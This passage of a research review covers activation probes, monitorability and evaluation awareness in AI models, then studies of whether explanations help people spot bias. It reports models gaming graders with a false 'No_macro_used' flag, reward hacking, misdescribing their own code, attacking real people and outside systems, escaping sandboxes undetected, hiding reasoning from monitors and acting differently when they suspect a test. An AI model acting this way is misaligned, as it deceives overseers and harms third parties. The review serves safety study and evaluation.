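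The method also missed cases. In the blackmail test, the model voiced suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the method flagged. The 50 sampled tokens often fell outside the short passage where the model voiced this suspicion, and even the descriptions of tokens next to that passage did not mention the suspicion. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise using the measure only to compare evaluations or conditions, not to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested.

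### White-box findings in later system cards

Developers describe new models and their safety tests in system cards. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview in April. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an unofficial digest of the card, Anthropic's investigators used SAE features with labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "avoiding suspicion", and relied on gradient attribution to choose the ones that mattered for an output. *Section 4b*, from the same digest, describes an automated system that regularly sampled training transcripts and monitored them using features for deception, cheating and awareness of being tested.

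Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a case from that audit in which Mythos Preview had to write a script without using macros, which are shortcuts that stand for longer pieces of code. It used one anyway and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value "True". The NLA's descriptions presented the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the work, although the model had not written anything about such a motive. Anyone who checked the rest of the script could see that the variable was false, but the motive, which the NLA added, is the hardest part to verify.

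Anthropic reports that a later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that its internals indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. Outside researchers reached a compatible result by questioning the model. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations, reported in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. The model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

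The November 2026 system card for Mythos 5.2 includes a measure of whether the model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. An investigator with interpretability tools reviews each audit transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the interpretability readings connect the awareness to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

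cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. A model that suspects a test might become more careful, or it might decide that nothing it does has real consequences. The CHIVE results, in which tools that read activations did not improve predictions about causes, are also a reason to doubt the judge's causal conclusions.

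### Probes that monitor continuously

An NLA is too slow to run on every conversation, but a probe requires almost no extra computation because the model computes the activations anyway. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google DeepMind trained probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. This is easier than detecting deception, since the probes only have to classify what the user wants, not whether the model is being honest.

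Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. A common design averages the scores of all the tokens, so the longer the text, the less any one passage affects the result. One of the team's alternatives, MultiMax, uses the highest-scoring tokens instead:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ · yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the activation of token j after some processing, and each vₕ is a separate set of learned weights. A maximum does not shrink as the text gets longer, but a long text also has more harmless tokens that might score highly by accident. The probe that the team selected averages the scores within windows of ten neighbouring tokens and takes the highest average, which makes it less sensitive to a single stray token.

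The probe's error rate was comparable to that of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. The team also combined the two approaches, using the probe alone for prompts it scored very high or very low and a language model for the rest. With the language model handling 8% of prompts, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars were wide. A cheaper combination still outperformed Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost.

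Kramár and colleagues combine false alarms and missed attacks into one weighted error rate and give the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. This makes sense for a service where attacks are rare, as the earlier lie-detection example showed, but a probe can do well on this measure and still miss a fair number of attacks.

Google now uses such probes in the public versions of Gemini. It has a commercial interest in showing that monitoring can work with little compute, but its team reports that the techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to them.

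*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) reports that a language model supplied the labels for a newer set of cybersecurity probes and that the evaluation excludes unlabeled passages. The measured accuracy is therefore the probes' agreement with that model on the passages it could label. It is not yet known whether the probes would work against a model that deliberately tried to evade them.

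Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability tools, has built probes to detect misconduct by the model itself. Its paper *Models know when they're reward hacking* (September 2026) concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score on a task without doing what the developers wanted. Goodfire tested three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of tasks for AI agents and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts. Its examples of reward hacking include copying a solution from memory, recognising an evaluation and reasoning about hidden tests. A model can do the last two and still solve the problem honestly, so the rate depends a good deal on how reward hacking is defined.

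The researchers used simple, invented code examples to find a direction in the activations by difference of means. To find out what it represented, they searched internet text for the passages that activated it most strongly. One was about computer makers who design machines to do well on speed tests, and another was about an image-processing program that cheated by hiding information in its output. The direction therefore seems to represent something more general than a quirk of the code examples.

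However, these passages only discuss cheating, so a probe based on the direction might also respond when a model considers a shortcut and rejects it, or reviews someone else's dishonest code. Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases missed by language models that read the chain of thought, and that they work well beyond their training data. To judge their value for monitoring, a developer would also want to know how often they flag honest work on similar tasks.

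Goodfire hopes to use the probes to pause training runs and repair the tasks that encourage cheating. A developer could go further and reward a model when its activations show no sign of cheating. Dubach worries that this would teach models to produce activations that pass the check, which would make activation readings much less useful for audits.

### How monitoring is getting harder

Most monitoring of AI agents relies on another language model, which reads the agent's actions and chain of thought. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the UK institute reports that many of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than it expected. Phoenix Tech's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the main figures.

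Monitors can read a model's reasoning partly because models have had to write it out to solve hard problems. Without writing any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. A monitor cannot find a motive in reasoning that the model never wrote down, so this trend makes methods that read activations more important.

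Recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still have trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words. The institute tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models do it in ordinary use.

In another experiment, the institute told models to try to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the least protected sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 without its usual safeguards escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused to take part in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all its runs (0.36 × 0.45). The monitor caught almost all the attempts that required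 the most complicated actions.

Developers report the same trend. Google DeepMind acknowledges that Gemini 4 Argon is harder to monitor than its predecessors, and OpenAI reports a significant decline in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told they are being monitored. These admissions have some credibility because they go against the companies' commercial interests. The institute still considers monitoring useful, especially where misconduct requires long reasoning or is hard to hide, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse on its own.

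### What awareness of tests does to the evidence

In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. A model can consider this without believing it, and a model that believes it may still behave as usual. But at that rate, 1,000 runs would include only about 40 in which the model did not consider the question. That is a small sample for estimating how the model behaves when it has no suspicion, and those runs may differ from the rest in other ways.

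An experiment by an outside researcher suggests that a model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly change its behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task designed to tempt models into cheating. Claude Fable 5.2, the publicly available version of the same underlying model, cheated in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of attempts without it and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers only one sentence and one task.

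peralice also nearly missed some of the cheating. Fable 5.2's accounts of its work seemed so honest that the automated grader's accusations looked like errors. On closer inspection, the model had described its solutions as using slightly different numbers from the ones in its code, and the differences mattered. The grader was right, and the model's own explanation was what made it look wrong.

When a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour becomes weaker evidence, because it may be behaving well only because of the test. Bad behaviour is less affected, since it still shows that the model can behave that way. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, because Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated.

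Improvements from one model to the next also become hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about why newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests based on the July incident. The explanation could be better training or greater awareness of being tested.

Tests for bias may have the same problem. Comparing résumés that differ only in the name is a well-known research design, and a model that recognised it might take more care than it would with a real application. An investigator with access to the activations could steer the model away from suspecting a test and repeat the comparison. Anthropic steered Opus 4.6 in this way on nine alignment tests. In the three where the NLA had detected awareness of being tested, the measured awareness fell steadily as the steering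 became stronger. Steering can have other effects too, so the repeated comparison would need a control, such as steering of the same strength in a random direction.

### Which findings get published, and what they miss

Developers choose which investigations to publish, and a clear explanation that other methods confirm makes a better case study. The Opus 4.6 cases therefore show that NLAs can lead investigators to a cause, but not how often they do. Estimating that would require counting the investigations in which the descriptions led to no cause or to the wrong one.

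The terms of an outside review limit how useful it is. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, a nonprofit evaluator, assesses Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked from the report alone, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. But when a developer holds a veto, readers cannot tell from the published reviews whether it has blocked others.

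Researchers rarely report what their searches missed. UK AISI's work on cheating is an example of good practice. UK AISI tested its monitor on cheating that people had identified by hand, to estimate how much the monitor missed, and described its counts as lower bounds.

In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. Staff came across these by accident in August while gathering material for METR, and found a fourth incident among them. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An initial scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, picked out 9.2 million, or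 about 2%, and Claude reviewed those.

The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is a useful but small check on the search, because there were only four incidents and Anthropic already knew what they looked like. A break-in also leaves traces that software can search for, such as web addresses, while a loan decision that depended on the applicant's religion would leave no such trace in the transcript.

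## Studies of whether explanations help people notice bias

Loan officers, recruiters and ordinary chatbot users rarely have access to a model's activations or thousands of test applications. They see an output, perhaps with an explanation, and decide whether to accept it.

Most experiments on whether explanations help people notice bias predate today's chatbots and used small statistical models. Explanations of such models can be exact, and if people miss the bias even then, the reason is not that the explanation was inaccurate.

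### Gender stated openly and gender behind a proxy

In *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Goyal, Baumler and colleagues asked 350 people to predict whether loan applicants would repay on time. The applications came from a lending website, but the researchers added an invented gender and university to each and trained models to favour men. Each participant first judged ten applications while seeing the model's predictions. The model predicted repayment for 60% of the men and 40% of the women.

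Some participants saw each applicant's gender. Others saw the university instead, which acted as a proxy for gender because attending a women's college counted against an applicant. In both groups, some participants also saw a bar chart of how much each detail contributed to the prediction.

People whose chart included gender were significantly more likely to call the model unfair than people who saw no chart. A chart that included the university made no significant difference to how fair people thought the model was. But in both versions, people with charts approved significantly fewer women than people without them, so the explanation made decisions less equal even when it exposed the bias.

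Participants' comments suggest that some treated the chart as information about the applicant. One wrote of an applicant from a women's college, "The applicant didn't go to a good college." People without charts relied more on their own opinions of the universities.

The researchers then told everyone that the model approved women at about 65% of the rate for men, below the 80% that US anti-discrimination law uses as a warning sign. They also told some people in the university version which colleges were associated with women. Everyone then judged ten more applications. In the university version, people without charts who learned both facts were more likely to call the model unfair, but their decisions did not become significantly more equal. People with charts approved more women than before, and their accuracy fell by about 1%.

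This improvement mostly offset the harm from the charts, since people who saw both charts and disclosures did not make significantly more equal decisions than people who saw neither. Some participants trusted the model even after learning it was biased. One reasoned that "if the AI is discriminating it probably has a good reason to".

Someone also had to measure the bias by comparing groups before it could be disclosed. The gap in this experiment was 20 percentage points, and many people still missed it when the cue was a university. Nobody could notice a bias of three or four points by reading ten loan decisions.

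### The same recommendations with different explanations

In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022), Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl had 600 people read 14 short biographies and decide whether each one described a professor or a teacher. An AI system recommended an answer each time. Six of its recommendations were wrong, all in line with gender stereotypes. It labeled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

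A third of the participants saw no explanation. The rest saw highlights on the words that LIME scored as most important. Half of these people saw highlights from a model that used job-related words such as "faculty" and "kindergarten", and the other half saw highlights from a model that used gender-related words such as pronouns and "husband". The two models made identical recommendations.

People rated the system's fairness at 3.53 out of 5 when the highlighted words were job-related and 2.54 when they were gendered, although it made the same mistakes in both cases. Their own accuracy was 59.5% without explanations, 56.9% with job-related highlights and 58.0% with gendered ones, and these differences were not statistically significant. Someone who followed every recommendation would have scored 57.1%.

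Gallaga's University of Texas summary, *When Should Humans Override AI?*, reports that people were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the system when the highlights were gendered than when they were job-related, but those overrides were no more accurate.

Even so, gendered highlights improved one measure of fairness. Without explanations, people mistook 41.3% of women professors for teachers, compared with 21.9% of men professors. Gendered highlights cut this gap from about 19 points to 10, partly because people mistook more of the men for teachers. People did not get better at spotting wrong recommendations. Job-related highlights widened the gap. A company could therefore make a stereotyped system seem fair, and make its users' decisions less equal, by choosing explanations that highlight only job-related words.

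### Looking for an unknown flaw

People in both experiments could guess that gender might matter. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) instead studied flaws that nobody would think of in advance. They trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a striped pattern that appeared only in pictures of one class. They asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend a classifier of dog breeds, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

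Some participants saw a heat map of important pixels, a form of attribution. Others saw scores for how much the model relied on named concepts, including the irrelevant cue, and others saw the training images that had most influenced an answer. A control group saw only the model's predictions. The researchers warned half the participants about possible irrelevant cues.

| Explanation | Flawed model, no warning | Flawed model, warning | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning |
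|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Heat map | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Concept scores | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

*Median ratings.*

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method worked without a warning, because no group clearly rejected the flawed model. This may be slightly too harsh, since even without a warning, people with heat maps or concept scores gave the flawed model a lower median rating than the sound one, while the control group rated them equally. But the flawed model's median rating of 3 means only that people were undecided, and that would probably not stop anyone from using it. Only the group with both concept scores and a warning rejected the model, and concept scores can include a cue only if someone has thought of it beforehand.

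The only comparable evidence for text, rather than images, is much thinner. Wang and colleagues, whose attribution scores could pick out biased hate-speech predictions automatically, also ran a test with six annotators. The annotators read 48 comments about race that a model had classified correctly. They looked at attributions from several methods and rated from 1 to 5 how much each prediction seemed to rely on racial bias. The researchers correlated these ratings with how much the prediction changed when they swapped the racial group in the comment.

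| Method | Correlation with measured bias | How easy to interpret (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, ignoring the sign | 0.433 | 2.92 |
| Attention | 0.402 | 2.26 |
| Occlusion | 0.342 | 2.78 |
| Kernel SHAP | 0.254 | 2.52 |
| Input-times-gradient, combined by length | 0.123 | 3.18 |
| Input-times-gradient, combined by averaging | −0.078 | 2.44 |

The annotators found input-times-gradient combined by length the easiest to interpret, but it barely helped them identify bias. Attention was among the most useful methods, although they found it the hardest to interpret. People's preferences are therefore a poor guide to which method a moderation team should use. But the study used so few comments that chance could explain many of the differences between methods. It also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the annotators would have done as well reading the comments alone.

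### Explanations written by language models

A chatbot's explanation is a written argument for its answer, which may make it more persuasive than a bar chart or highlighted words. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested this with people who could not check the answers themselves. Different groups saw a model's reasoning, a summary of that reasoning, or an explanation the model wrote afterwards. The reasoning and the after-the-fact explanations both made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. The study concerns correctness, not demographic bias, which should be even harder to notice in a single answer.

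Explanations can do more harm when they are meant to mislead. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (2025), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed 589 Americans 20 news headlines each, some true and some false. Participants rated each headline from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), received a verdict from an AI system and could then revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Of the participants, 289 saw only verdicts and 300 also saw explanations written by GPT-3, an early language model, according to an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024).

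| | Effect of a wrong verdict alone | Further effect of an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in false headlines | +0.71 | +0.32 |
| Belief in true headlines | −1.72 | −0.72 |

*Points on the five-point scale.*

The wrong verdict caused most of the harm, and adding the explanation increased that harm by a little under half. Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This difference doesn't necessarily mean that the deceptive explanations were better arguments, because people's first ratings may have been mostly on the correct side of the scale, which would have left honest explanations less to change.

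Deceptive explanations were less effective when they were logically invalid, meaning that they could be true without making the verdict true. People's belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower after an invalid explanation than after a valid one. For true headlines, validity made no significant difference. The experiment used only 28 headlines, so some of the effect may come from the particular headlines that had invalid explanations.

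People who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not significantly more resistant to deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline's topic were slightly more likely to believe a false headline after reading a deceptive explanation.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how conversations with newer models, which can respond to objections, affect people's beliefs. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model instructed to argue for or against it. The models could persuade people in either direction, although large changes of belief were more common when the model argued against the theory. A later correction reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Instructing the model to use only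 accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, and GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. Both safeguards depend on whoever controls the model, so they don't protect people from an operator who wants to deceive them.

### How a good reason can support a wrong answer

Part of the effect also occurs without AI. Danry and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by Ellen Langer and co-workers in which people complied more often with a request when it came with a reason, even a trivial or nonsensical one. Schoeffer and colleagues describe a similar result from 2019, in which explanations that contained no information about an AI system could produce about as much trust as real ones.

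Even a careful reader can go wrong, because an explanation is evidence for an answer only if wrong answers tend to come with worse explanations. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time, and its explanations sound convincing for 90% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Among answers with a convincing explanation, the share that are right is

(0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.8) ≈ 72%.

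A convincing explanation should therefore raise the reader's confidence by only two points. If it raises confidence by 20 points, nearly all of the increase is unjustified. The reader can't easily correct for this without knowing how often the model writes convincing explanations for wrong answers.

Checking each explanation also takes effort, so people may rely on a general opinion of the system instead. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) cites evidence that attitudes toward AI predict better than demographics whether people detect its errors, and that people with favourable attitudes rely on it too much. In Danry's experiment, people who trusted AI more were more easily misled by verdicts given without explanations, but trust did not significantly increase the additional effect of explanations.

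### When explanations have helped

Explanations are most likely to help when they make an answer easier to check. Schoeffer and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan in which explanations greatly improved people's accuracy at detecting deception. They caution that accuracy can improve because people follow an accurate system more often, even if they get no better at noticing its mistakes. They also cite a review of earlier experiments, most of which found that explanations did not significantly improve accuracy.

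Changing how people use the system may help more than changing the explanation. Danry and colleagues describe an experiment on food choices that limited access to the AI's recommendations so that people thought for themselves first. This significantly reduced overreliance, but participants found it more demanding. In another experiment, the system turned its explanation into a question. People who received these questions recognised flawed arguments better than people who received ordinary explanations from a system that was always right.

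To address bias, Schoeffer and colleagues suggest telling decision-makers directly how a system treats different groups. Goyal's experiment included such disclosures, but they made decisions more equal only for people who also had charts and saw the university instead of gender. An organisation that has measured a bias would do better to correct the model, if it can, than to rely on staff to compensate.

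### What EU law promises

Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk AI systems, including systems that assess creditworthiness or select job applicants. It applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on someone who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that used the system must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right was due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, a July 2026 article in The National Law Review, reports that an amendment has postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, with the first now due on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it covers only systems that count as high-risk, so people may not be able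 to rely on it before then. A lender can describe the system's role without explainability methods. To identify the main elements of a decision, it could use attribution and check the result by rerunning the model with the important details changed. A rejected applicant could then correctly learn that her university counted against her. But judging by Goyal's results, she might not recognise this as gender bias. She also could not confirm it without knowing how the lender had treated other applicants, which Article 86 does not require it to tell her.
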